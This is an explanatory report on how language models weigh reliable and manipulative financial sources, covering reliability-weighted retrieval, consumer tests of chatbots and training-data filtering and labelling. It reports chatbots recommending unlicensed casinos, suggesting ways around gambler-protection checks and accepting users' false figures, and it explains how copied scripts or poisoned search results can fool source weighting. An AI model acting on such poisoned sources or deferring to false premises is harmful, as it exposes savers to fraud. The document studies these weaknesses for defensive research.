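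When a user asks a question, the system adds up the weights behind each answer:

$$\text{score}(u)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=u} v_i,\qquad v_i=N w_i-1$$

Here *y* is a source's answer, *w* is the source's estimated reliability and *v* is its weight. *N* is the number of possible answers, which Hwang and colleagues usually set to the number of sources. A source that picks among *N* answers at random is right one time in *N*, so its weight is zero.

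In one example, two unreliable sources gave November 2018 as the return date of the television series *Shameless*, and one reliable source gave the correct date, November 2017. A plain majority vote chose 2018, but RA-RAG chose 2017. RA-RAG also performed well in simulations where up to seven of nine sources were right only 10% of the time, whereas majority voting performed much worse once there were more than four such sources.

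On real claims, the estimates were close to the fact-checkers' verdicts. RA-RAG estimated that one politician's statements were true 17.5% of the time, and PolitiFact's figure was 16.5%. For a social media account that posted breaking news, the estimate was 66% and the true figure was 74%, probably because few other sources had covered such recent events. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialized topics pose the same problem. Claims about an obscure crypto token would be hard to assess for the same reason.

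### One regulator and three promotional sites

An invented example shows what the method depends on. Suppose a regulator and three promotional sites answer the same ten checking questions about investment firms. The regulator is always right. Each promotional site is right about four questions and makes up answers to the other six. On every question, at least one site happens to agree with the regulator, and no two sites make up the same answer.

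In the first vote, the correct answer to each question gets at least two votes and every false answer gets one. The regulator therefore agrees with the winning answer every time, and each promotional site agrees with it 40% of the time. With four possible answers, the regulator's weight is 4 × 1 − 1 = 3, and each site's weight is 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6. When a saver asks whether a platform has a license, the three sites say yes and the regulator says no. The sites would win a simple majority vote, but the regulator wins the weighted vote by 3 to 1.8.

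Now suppose the sites copy one script. They are still right about the same number of questions, but they all give the same false answer to each of the other six. On those questions they outvote the regulator by three to one, so the system takes their answer as correct.

| | Sites invent their own answers | Sites copy one script |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's estimated reliability | 100% | 40% |
| Each site's estimated reliability | 40% | 100% |
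| Weight for "no license" | 3 | 0.6 |
| Weight for "licensed" | 1.8 | 9 |

The sites are as inaccurate as before, but the system now rates them as perfectly accurate and the regulator as unreliable. Repeating the vote doesn't help, because the new weights favor the same answers. Cross-checking fails here because the sites' mistakes are not independent.

Even with correct weights, enough copies could outvote the regulator. If the regulator kept its weight of 3 and three more copies appeared with a weight of 0.6 each, the six sites would win by 3.6 to 3. RA-RAG partly protects against this by consulting only a few sources, four in the main experiments, starting with the most reliable. Correct weights would always place the regulator among those four, leaving room for at most three copies, but under the mistaken weights four copies would be enough to exclude it.

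A promoter could also get a high weight without copying anyone, by publishing accurate market news and lying only about the platform. The system gives each source a single weight for all subjects, so a long record of correct share prices would also raise the weight of a false claim about a license. The harm would be similar to that in the tag experiments, where models absorbed the rare false statements of a usually reliable source.

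Counting all copies of a script as one source would restore the regulator's advantage in the example, if the system could recognize reworded copies. A developer could also give official registers a fixed weight that no number of other sites can override. The system could then determine whether a platform has a license, but not whether its advertised returns are real. It would still have to confirm that the page belongs to the regulator.

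## Observation of chatbots that people use for money questions

In the experiments on conflicting documents, researchers chose what each model read, but a consumer chatbot finds its own pages or answers from what it learned in training, and the user often can't tell which. Raconteur reports a Lloyds Bank estimate that more than 28 million UK adults used such products for financial guidance in a year. Consumer groups, journalists and companies have tested these chatbots by asking ordinary questions and grading the replies.

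### Omissions and invented rules

The widely repeated figure that chatbots get money questions wrong 57% of the time comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn sells AI tools to financial advice firms, so it benefits if people distrust free chatbots. According to Mint, Saturn had an experienced paraplanner (someone who prepares the research behind an adviser's recommendations) put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential.

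The table shows pass rates calculated from the figures in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). The rates exclude one model that its developer had retired.

| Models and questions | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models, all questions | 43% |
| All 17, easiest questions (no calculation) | 54% |
| All 17, hard questions | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
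| Paid models | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (the best) | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the worst free model) | 18% |

A human adviser might also fail this standard, especially in a single written reply. Some of the coverage made the results look worse than they were. CNews' *ИИ врет вам всегда* ("AI always lies to you", 2026) has 99% in its headline, but only some models reached that figure, and only on the hard questions.

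More than half of the failures were omissions. Saturn classed 37.1% as generally incomplete, and another 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. For example, one free model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest rates first but did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have worse consequences than a credit card balance.

Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. One model produced the false claim that graduates can stop repaying their student loans if they move abroad. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* notes that moving abroad can raise the repayments. A wrong answer about pensions could have left a saver with a tax charge of up to £17,500.

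These errors can be expensive, but they don't show that a model failed to distinguish expert advice from fraudulent advice. A model trained only on sound guides could still forget to mention council tax or, by Kalai and Vempala's argument, misstate an obscure rule. Some "invented" rules may also have been copied from people who believed them, since graduates on a forum might well think that leaving the country ends their repayments. Checking this would require searching for the false rule in web text and in the pages the chatbot opened. None of the error categories that Randall reports covers advice taken from a manipulative source.

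Researchers at King's College London found that most of the AI tools they tested gave overly cautious investment advice, which sacrificed long-term growth for little extra protection. A model that had picked up promoters' habits would more likely recommend too much risk, although post-training could hide their influence.

### The sources behind the answers

In 2026 the British consumer organization Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common money questions. Its researchers looked at the tools' sources and scored the answers on five criteria, including accuracy and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 60% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 68% for Gemini. Some errors resembled those in Saturn's test. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

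The sources were sometimes poor. When Which? asked about investing, AI Overviews linked to a US enthusiast's YouTube video that promoted shares. For a question about ISAs (tax-free savings accounts), it linked to an Instagram clip. Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a paid advertisement for a company that buys homes for cash, often below market value.

In an earlier test, from September 2025, Which? asked six tools how to claim a tax refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the free government service alongside companies that charge high fees to make the claim. Which? had seen reports that some companies of this kind submit fraudulent claims.

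These cases bear more directly on the question than Saturn's, because users received a promoter's page alongside a sound one or instead of it. But a link to a video does not prove that the assistant treated the video's claims as true, and an advertisement reflects a commercial decision by the company that runs the product rather than anything the model learned.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the rankings, at least. Perplexity had the highest accuracy score in 2025 and tied for the lowest in 2026, although the questions and products had changed in between. Microsoft said it does not intend Copilot to replace professional advice. OpenAI said its own tests, with search enabled, produced different results.

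### Unlicensed casinos

Gambling is a clearer test than most financial topics because a regulator's register shows which casinos are licensed. In March 2026 the Guardian reported on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. According to ABP Live's *AI Chatbots Now Suggest Illegal Casinos*, reporters could get all five to recommend casinos that were not licensed to operate in the UK. Some also compared the casinos' bonuses or suggested ways around checks that protect gamblers.

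*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports on a partner investigation of seven chatbots in ten European countries. Three quarters of the replies recommended casinos without a European license. Many of the prompts asked for sites that skip identity checks or ignore self-exclusion schemes, which let people block their own access to gambling. The replies to those prompts are stronger evidence that chatbots comply with bad requests than that they fail to recognize bad casinos.

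Other prompts asked only for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT answered such a prompt with ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Even this wording is not quite neutral, because casino marketing uses the same terms, and they may lead a search engine or the model itself to promotional text. Claude was the most likely of the seven chatbots to avoid naming unlicensed casinos.

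Assistants also made false statements about licenses. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a test in which ten assistants answered nine questions. Every assistant named a casino without a Dutch license at least once, and three listed such casinos as legal. The organization behind the test has a commercial interest in where players look for casinos, because it runs a quality mark for gambling affiliates, websites that earn money by referring players.

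Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames training data. He told Peigné and Portocarrero that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages and that models learn this marketing language "as a primary dialect". His explanation amounts to frequency matching and may be right, but neither investigation tested it. The assistants could instead have found the promotional pages by searching the web when they answered. Microsoft told the reporters that Copilot draws on various websites, which suggests this second explanation. OpenAI said that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behavior, and that in this case ChatGPT had given factual information and lawful alternatives.

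### Fake shops

The best figures on how often assistants lead people to fraudsters come from shopping. Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands in September 2026. About 9% of the 6,795 answers showed a site that Podqi classed as risky. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, 57% of the answers that included a risky site presented it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% gave a warning. Assistants therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers. When its answers included a risky site, ChatGPT warned users 24% of the time and Perplexity 2%. Some warnings were of little use. For example, ChatGPT told one user that fake Birkenstocks are common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited as a source a look-alike site that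 was no longer online.

"Risky" covers more than fraud. Of the 718 risky sites, 351 impersonated a brand or sold suspected counterfeits, and 367 were dead. Podqi counted the dead sites because a fraudster could buy their addresses later. It used AI to classify the sites, with a different model in each round of testing. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* gives a higher figure from the same research, with over 18% of answers drawing on a fake, infringing or invalid site. That figure may include sites that an assistant consulted but did not show.

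The wording of the question had a large effect on how often chatbots showed risky sites. When Podqi asked for a brand's regional websites, 16% of answers showed a risky site, including answers about brands that had no regional shops. When it simply asked where to buy the brand, only 6% of answers did, but just one of those 82 answers carried a warning. Asking for regional sites implies that they exist, and a fraudster can set up a fake one when the brand has none. A saver who asks for the official app of a fund that has no app could run into the same problem.

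OpenAI said it was improving its safeguards against misleading sites. Google said Gemini can make mistakes and shows links so users can check its answers. Perplexity said it never claims to be 100% accurate.

### Insurance, banking and investment

Somantra, an Australian company that helps brands appear in AI answers, studied 2.4 million citations in answers about insurance from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. It identified 38 sites as spam or dubious operations built to attract citations. These sites supplied 1.97% of ChatGPT's citations and 0.10% of Google's. ChatGPT cited one of them 5,366 times, though the site had no license to give financial advice in Australia and no verifiable business behind it.

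In this case, manipulative financial text reached an assistant's answers in bulk. Six of the sites had similar names and nearly identical page structures, and their citations peaked together during the season when Australians renew their insurance. Somantra thinks one operator or a coordinated group may have built them. A citation count does not measure how much bad advice users received, because a spam site can copy correct information from an insurer.

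Assistants have also given answers that could expose people to fraud. The security company Netcraft asked four assistants about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of AI-generated answers. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* reports that in New Zealand, Google's AI Overviews labelled an email address as legitimate while a scammer was using it to pose as Google.

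None of these investigations documents an assistant recommending a fraudulent investment. This is consistent with Powdthavee's controlled experiment, in which models almost always warned against frauds that a user described to them. But the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such recommendations are rare, because the investigations were about other things. Few fraud victims complain to anyone, and those who do may not mention that a chatbot gave them the link.

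Regulators have not settled who is responsible for bad AI guidance. The FCA commissioned the Mills Review, which concluded that AI will probably become a defining force in retail finance and discussed whether consumers could claim compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice. According to Which?, they currently cannot. The FCA's own researchers have also run pilots with language models. One task in *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) was to write simple definitions, which tests how clearly a model explains terms, not whether it resists fraud.

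### Separating search from learning

All of these investigations have trouble establishing why an assistant recommends a fake shop, because the answer alone seldom shows the cause. The assistant may be relying on a page it has just retrieved, an old claim it learned in pretraining, or a habit from post-training, such as going along with whatever the user assumes.

In 2025, Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the allowance was actually £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake, while ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice based on the wrong figure. ChatGPT and Copilot may not have learned the limit, or they may have learned it but used the user's figure anyway. Asking them separately what the allowance was would have helped distinguish these explanations.

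To test better for scams, researchers would ask the same model the same question with search off and then with search on, saving every page the model retrieved. They would then ask again, supplying all the saved pages except the suspect one. They would need to repeat each step many times, because answers vary. A writer at Which? asked ChatGPT the same question about savings rates several times and got different information from different sources.

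| When the bad recommendation appears | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| With search off and with search on | Something learned in training |
| Only with search on, until researchers remove the suspect page | That page, and the model's trust in it |
| Only with search on, even without the suspect page | Other retrieved pages, or a change in how the model answers when it searches |
| Only with search off | Missing or outdated knowledge that search corrects |

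The comparison would have gaps because a model can't recommend a site from memory if the site appeared after its training ended, and it may decline to name any site with search off. Researchers should also ask the model about claims, such as whether a fund can guarantee 2% a day. A bad answer with search off would still not show whether pretraining or post-training was responsible.

None of the investigations published such a comparison. Ross and Lo compared recommendations made with and without search, but they used a fixed menu of products, so no scam could be recommended.

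According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the marketing agency Fractl tested part of this question by inventing a company and placing it among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others did so less often or with caveats. The newest model, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company.

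The models could not have learned about this invented company in training, so the false information must have come from the search results. But Claude Fable 5 treated the company differently than the other models did, most likely because it was trained differently. A developer could therefore reduce the harm by improving either the search results or the training that determines whether a model relies on a bad page.

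In June 2026, ChatGPT gave shoppers links to cloned Russell & Bromley shops that took payments and delivered nothing. The British shoe and bag retailer had gone into administration that January, and its official website had disappeared. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that Anna Jones of Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, suspected that somebody had "poisoned" the data behind the model. OpenAI then removed the sites from its search index, which suggests that retrieval supplied the links. But a model trained before January would also have learned that the brand had a genuine online shop, which could have made it more likely to mistake a clone for the real one.

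## Attempts to select, weight or label training text by source

Before training begins, a developer who wants a model to learn more from financial planners than from promoters can delete the promoters' pages, give them less weight, or keep them with a label. Researchers have tried all three methods on general text, mostly to make training cheaper or models less offensive. None of their experiments used investment scams, and hardly any measured truthfulness.

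### Filtering pages by quality

Many developers filter web text with a classifier, a small program that gives each page a quality score. FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of English web pages, is a typical result. According to *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), the language model Llama 3 70B first rated about 410,000 pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). A much smaller classifier then learned to predict those ratings and scored the whole collection. FineWeb-Edu includes only pages with a rounded score of at least 3.

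The DCLM developers selected their collection with fastText, a kind of classifier that needs less computing power. It compares a page's words and short phrases with those of text that the developers consider good. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on training small models, describes another classifier of this kind. Its good examples included highly rated web pages, textbook-style writing and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. Its bad examples were raw text from a range of sources.

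These classifiers score how closely a page resembles teaching material, without checking whether it is true. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough for it to pass the filter. The filter could therefore keep a fraudulent promotion that opens with a clear lesson on compound interest, and remove a victim's angry, badly spelled warning about it.

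Filtered text usually produces better models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the filtering classifier mostly keeps pages that are far from most of its bad examples, and that the improvement does not come from the remaining pages being closer to its good examples. If the bad examples are ordinary web pages, few of them will be polished promotions, so the classifier is unlikely to reject such a promotion.

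The benefit also shrinks with repeated filtering. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) started with DCLM pages, which had already passed the fastText classifier, and kept the 70% with the highest scores. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on these pages averaged 56.0 on ten standard tests, up from 55.7 without the extra filtering. Its score on commonsense questions fell from 64.8 to 62.9.

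### What a model loses without bad examples

Even a filter that removed only false text might do some harm, since Ravfogel and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs some false text to learn to recognize falsehood. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues report a similar trade-off with toxic language. Their models trained without toxic pages wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it.

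In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's internal representation of toxicity became more distinct as they added toxic text to its pretraining data. The model wrote more toxic text by default, but they could then steer it away from toxicity with less damage to its other abilities.

Fraud may be different because so much honest text describes it. A perfect filter for fraudulent text would keep regulators' alerts, court reports and newspaper investigations, which list the warning signs. A model trained on them could probably still reject an offer of a guaranteed 40% return. It might do worse on a subtle pitch, since warnings seldom reproduce the long, friendly conversations that make a fraud convincing. A crude keyword filter would do more harm because it would delete the warnings along with the scams.

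A developer who filtered out fraud could try to teach the model about it later, but there is no sign that training on the clean text first would help. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that training on text its classifiers rated highly did not make models learn lower-rated text any faster.

### Counting trusted text more heavily

Instead of deleting a promoter's page, a developer can reduce its influence by multiplying the usual training penalty by a number that depends on the source:

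$$\text{loss}=-\sum_i w_{s(i)}\,\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a piece of text, *x<sub><i</sub>* is everything before it in the document, and *w<sub>s(i)</sub>* is the weight of its source. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training, and giving a source a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting it. Sampling a trusted source five times as often has the same average effect as giving it a weight of 5, except that the model may start to memorize the repeated pages.

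How much this helps depends on whether the context reveals who is writing. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which experts wrote 60% of the pages about a scheme and promoters wrote the rest. It shows what a model that fitted its training text perfectly would predict if the experts' pages had a weight of 5.

| What the context shows | Probability of "invest", equal weights | Probability of "invest", experts' weight 5 |
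|---|---|---|
| No information about the author | 39% | 13% |
| Credential, which 80% of promoters display | 37% | 12% |
| No credential, when 10% of promoters display it | 82% | 53% |
| Certainty that a promoter is writing | 95% | 95% |

Weighting therefore improves the model's default answer, even when promoters have copied the experts' credentials. It makes no difference when the source is obviously a promoter, because no other source is plausible. The model could still learn what promoters write, which would help it recognize them but also allow it to imitate them. The method also depends on accurate sorting, because a promotion filed under expert advice would also count five times.

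Most research on data mixtures adjusts the shares of broad categories rather than individual sources. Gao and colleagues note that these adjustments can improve pretraining but require a set of categories, which are usually coarse, and a target score, which may not reflect how well the finished model performs. They also cite Wettig and colleagues (2025), who show that quality filters change the mixture of subjects as a side effect. Raising the share of "finance" would not help much with fraud, because that category includes both prospectuses and scams.

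Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a financial model from 2023, on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Some 82% of the financial text came from web pages, and the rest was news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own output. Companies can face legal penalties for false filings, which is a better reason to trust filings than their style. Press releases are promotional. Anyone weighting this collection by reliability would have to treat filings and press releases differently, and would still have to assess the web pages.

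### Filtering, weighting and tags in one experiment

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several methods of training models to avoid offensive language, personal information or, for a separate collection of computer code, breaches of a style guide. They pretrained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens, using the same data for each method. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the text.

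Filtering removed the documents with the worst average scores. Weighting multiplied the training objective for each sentence by exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the sentence's score and *β* is a setting the researchers chose. For offensive language, *R* ran from −1 for a certainly toxic sentence to 0 for a harmless one. The toxic sentence counts 37% as much as the harmless one when *β* is 1, but almost nothing when *β* is 0.1, which effectively filters it out.

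In tagging, the researchers kept all the text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. After training, they had the model generate text starting from the "good" marker.

Tags gave the best overall results. They lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 and barely reduced the model's general ability. Filtering also greatly cut unwanted content, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method. Weighting removed only a little unwanted content and lowered general ability considerably.

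Korbak and colleagues also tried *unlikelihood training*, which penalizes a model for giving high probability to the words of a bad sentence. It worked well against toxicity but had little effect on personal information. It could be a poor choice for fraud because a scam consists mostly of words that honest advisers also use.

Tags worked better when models saw them throughout training. These models scored 0.0013 for personal information, compared with 0.0018 for models that saw tags only in the second half. This suggests that unwanted behavior is easier to prevent than to correct later, at least in small models. But the same scorers supplied the tags and graded the results, so a model could do well partly by learning to produce faults that the scorers missed. Every model also continued to produce worse text under repeated attacks with hostile prompts.

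A similar experiment with financial fraud would need a much better scorer. A single sentence is often enough to identify an insult, but "withdrawals take two working days" reads the same whether the platform is legitimate or fraudulent. Tags would also help only if the prompt included the right one when a saver asked a question. A developer could always add the "good" tag, but the model's answer would then reflect whatever the scorer had rated as good.

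### Control codes that name the source

A label can name a source without judging it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a *control code*, such as a code for Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular forum. The model learned the probability of a text *x* given its code *c*:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

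This is ordinary next-word prediction with a code for the source at the start of the text, so the model does not have to infer the source. The researchers could then change the code while keeping the prompt the same. Given the prompt "My neighbor is", the model wrote a complaint about neighbors acting like jerks when the code was for a relationships forum, and a story about a neighbor threatening to sue over a swimming pool when it was for a legal forum.

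The same model can also estimate which part of the training data a passage most resembles, by comparing how probable the passage is under each code. With codes for regulators and known promoters, this might help to flag a suspicious page. Neither use makes the model more truthful. Given the code for a promoter's forum, the model would produce a promoter's advice more reliably.

### A token that marks useful facts

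Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a source label can help a model learn facts from text that is mostly junk. The useful eighth of their training text consisted of invented biographies, each of which the model saw 100 times in varied wording. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared no more than once. Training on this mixture reduced the amount of useful knowledge a model could store for its size by up to a factor of 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone.

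Putting one special token in front of every useful biography limited the loss to a factor of two. When the model saw each of these biographies 300 times instead of 100, the loss disappeared. The researchers gave the model no information about what the token meant. They conclude that models can learn on their own which web domains are rich in knowledge, and they suggest adding domain names to all pretraining text.

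However, the junk in this experiment consisted of facts about other people, each too rare to learn, and did not contradict the useful biographies. Favoring the tagged text helped the model in training because that text's facts were repeated, but a promoter's claims can be repeated too. If 500 sites carry the same script, a model might learn from their labels to favor those sites as sources of facts.

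Another version of the experiment replaced the junk with endless variations on facts about only 1,000 people. This did not reduce what the model learned from the useful biographies. Copied scam scripts might therefore leave a model with enough capacity to learn sound financial facts, but it would learn the scripts as well.

### Web addresses in front of documents

*Metadata conditioning* applies this idea to real web pages. For the first 90% of pretraining, Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text, but did not train the model to predict the name. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. This final phase was essential, since a model trained only with domain names averaged 50.3 on the ten tests when the names were missing.

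| How the researchers trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Extra quality filtering, 160 billion tokens | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary training, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| Web addresses, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The model trained with addresses matched the average score of a model trained on 50% more text. Of the results from these labelling experiments, the one on TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring truthfulness, but it is weak evidence. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of about three points could easily be chance. Extra filtering or more text raised the score by nearly as much, so the addresses may have made the model slightly better in general without teaching it which sources to trust.

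A further test supports this reading: when the researchers replaced each address with a random code, the average score was still 56.7. The labels only had to show which pages came from the same place, without naming it as, say, Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give priority to useful groups of pages, or may just organize what it learns better without distinguishing pages by quality, but they could not tell which.

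Putting a web address before a question gave some control over the finished model's answers. On commonsense questions, with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan. Even an invented address with a suitable name could help. A developer could use such an address to encourage careful financial answers, but a promoter could also benefit by choosing a domain name that sounds official.

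Grouping pages by address also works better for established publishers than for scams. The most common 2% of addresses accounted for 65% of the documents, and each of the others had fewer than about 100. If a fraudulent site moves to a new address after a month, the model can learn little about the old address and would have no record of the new one.

### Short questions and null results

Later studies found that training with labels can make a model worse at inferring the source of unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial text from 32 combinations of grammatical rules, with two possible rules at each of five levels. In half of the training sequences, labels revealed some or all of the rules. They then gave the models the beginning of a new sequence without labels and checked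 whether the completions were grammatical.

| Labels shown in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One level | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three levels | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five levels | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model trained with detailed labels apparently came to depend on them. When the prompt was short, its internal state contained almost no information about which rules applied. Longer prompts gave it enough clues to recover.

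Savers often ask short questions, such as "Is this platform any good?", which give little indication of whether the relevant training text came from experts or promoters. On such questions, a model that relied on labels during training might have a worse default than one that always had to infer the source. However, Higuchi and colleagues used artificial grammars, which are very different from financial advice. A final training phase without labels, which they did not use, may reduce the problem.

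In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found some evidence of the same pattern in real text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Labelling the text with full web addresses raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five examples, but only to 46.9 when it included none. Labels for quality or topic had no clear benefit, and adding quality scores to the addresses removed the benefit of the addresses. They also failed to reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues had reported from training with addresses first and without them at the end, possibly because the data and test suite were different.

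Quality scores may have shown no benefit because FineWeb-Edu had already lost its low-scoring pages, so the labels could only distinguish three grades of fairly good text. In the later study *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues used the classifier's score to one decimal place, which sped up training about as much as URLs did. Combining the two gave no further benefit. The scores measured educational value, and none of the nine tests in either study measured truthfulness.

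*Beyond URLs* also tried putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it. Even the coarse quality score helped a little there, with an average of 47.1. A label at the end may suit financial text better than one at the start, because the model has to learn to recognize an "unlicensed promoter" from the text of the page instead of being given the label first. Nobody has tried putting reliability labels at the end.

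### Models that cite their training documents

*Source-aware training* trains a model to name the document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, wrote 100,000 documents about invented people and gave each document a short identifier. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all of them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

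The model did not learn to cite correctly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. When the researchers repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. Its first choice of document was correct for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.

Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A version that added less text used the identifier only once, at the end, and trained the model to recall the rest of the document before citing it. Both versions needed several shuffled copies of each document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the method to sources that developers already consider reliable.

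The higher share of right answers reflects better recall. The model never had to decide which source to believe, because every fact appeared in only one original document and no document contradicted another. The citation could still help a saver. If an assistant attributed the claim of a 2% daily return to the platform's own website, the saver would have a reason to doubt it. But the citation is wrong half the time, so the assistant might instead attribute the claim to a regulator.

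### Where reliability labels come from

Any of these methods would need labels for millions of sites, but people have rated only a tiny share of them. One option is to predict the missing ratings from how people treat a source. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 52 measures of a web domain's history on Wikipedia, such as how long links to it survive and what kind of editor removes them. For labels, they used a list in which English Wikipedia's editors class 184 domains as generally reliable and 872 as unreliable to some degree.

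For English articles about climate change, the classifier identified 83% of the unreliable domains and 80% of the reliable ones. Domains permanently removed by registered editors were more likely to be unreliable. Accuracy was clearly lower in languages with fewer active editors.

Because the classifier doesn't use the text of the page, a promoter can't improve a site's score by writing better. But a trading platform that launched last week has no history on Wikipedia for the classifier to use, and the researchers tested five subjects that did not include finance. Their list also agreed only loosely with another well-known index of unreliable news sites, so a model's labels would depend on whose ratings the developer chose.

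In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) scored the text itself. They collected over 140,000 statements from web articles and gave each a base score from three media-rating services' ratings of its source. Most of these scores were high, so the researchers damaged some articles to create unreliable ones and multiplied their base scores by a factor that depended on the type of damage. For an article with a base score of 0.9, changing the numbers halved the score to 0.45, while repeating some words lowered it only to about 0.86.

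A one-billion-parameter model learned to predict these scores with an average error of 0.09 on sources that were not in its training data. When its scores were converted to "reliable" or "unreliable", it correctly labeled 71% to 82% of the claims in outside fact-checked collections. It did better than the systems the researchers compared it with, but it would still mislabel a lot of text.

The main concern for finance is that a model trained on these scores learns to treat clean writing as reliable, which would help a careful fraudster. Several of the types of damage, such as misspellings and stray punctuation, affect how a text looks more than what it claims. The researchers got the factors by asking three language models how much of the original information a reader could recover, which they admit is not the same as reliability.

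### Authority, paid promotion and minority views

An objection to all source labels is that authoritative sources can be wrong. The analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the SEC from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud, and the SEC did not stop it before it collapsed in 2008. During those years, labels based on standing would have ranked Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq exchange, above Markopolos.

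Developers could label each source by how often its claims proved true when checked, as some retrieval systems do when they answer questions. This works for claims about license numbers, fees and past returns. It would not have exposed Madoff in time, because he paid his clients' withdrawals for decades. Labels would therefore have to change when new evidence appeared, and a model already trained on the old labels would need further training.

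Reputable outlets also carry paid promotion, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every article from a source the same starting score, whatever its quality. Scoring articles this way could do more harm than using no labels, because a model that has learned to treat a newspaper as reliable may learn the claims in its advertisements more readily, as happened with the rare false statements in the tag experiments.

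Labeling individual sentences would help. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents. A publisher's "sponsored" notice could supply some of these labels, but FINRA's review of social media posts found that many promoters leave it out. Someone would have to detect the undisclosed advertisements, which is the problem the labels were supposed to solve.

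Filtering by source can also remove sound views that are uncommon or informally expressed. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites research in which quality classifiers removed good text because it was in dialect or colloquial language. In finance, filtering might remove advice that immigrant communities share about sending money home, or a forum user's correct warning about a popular fund.

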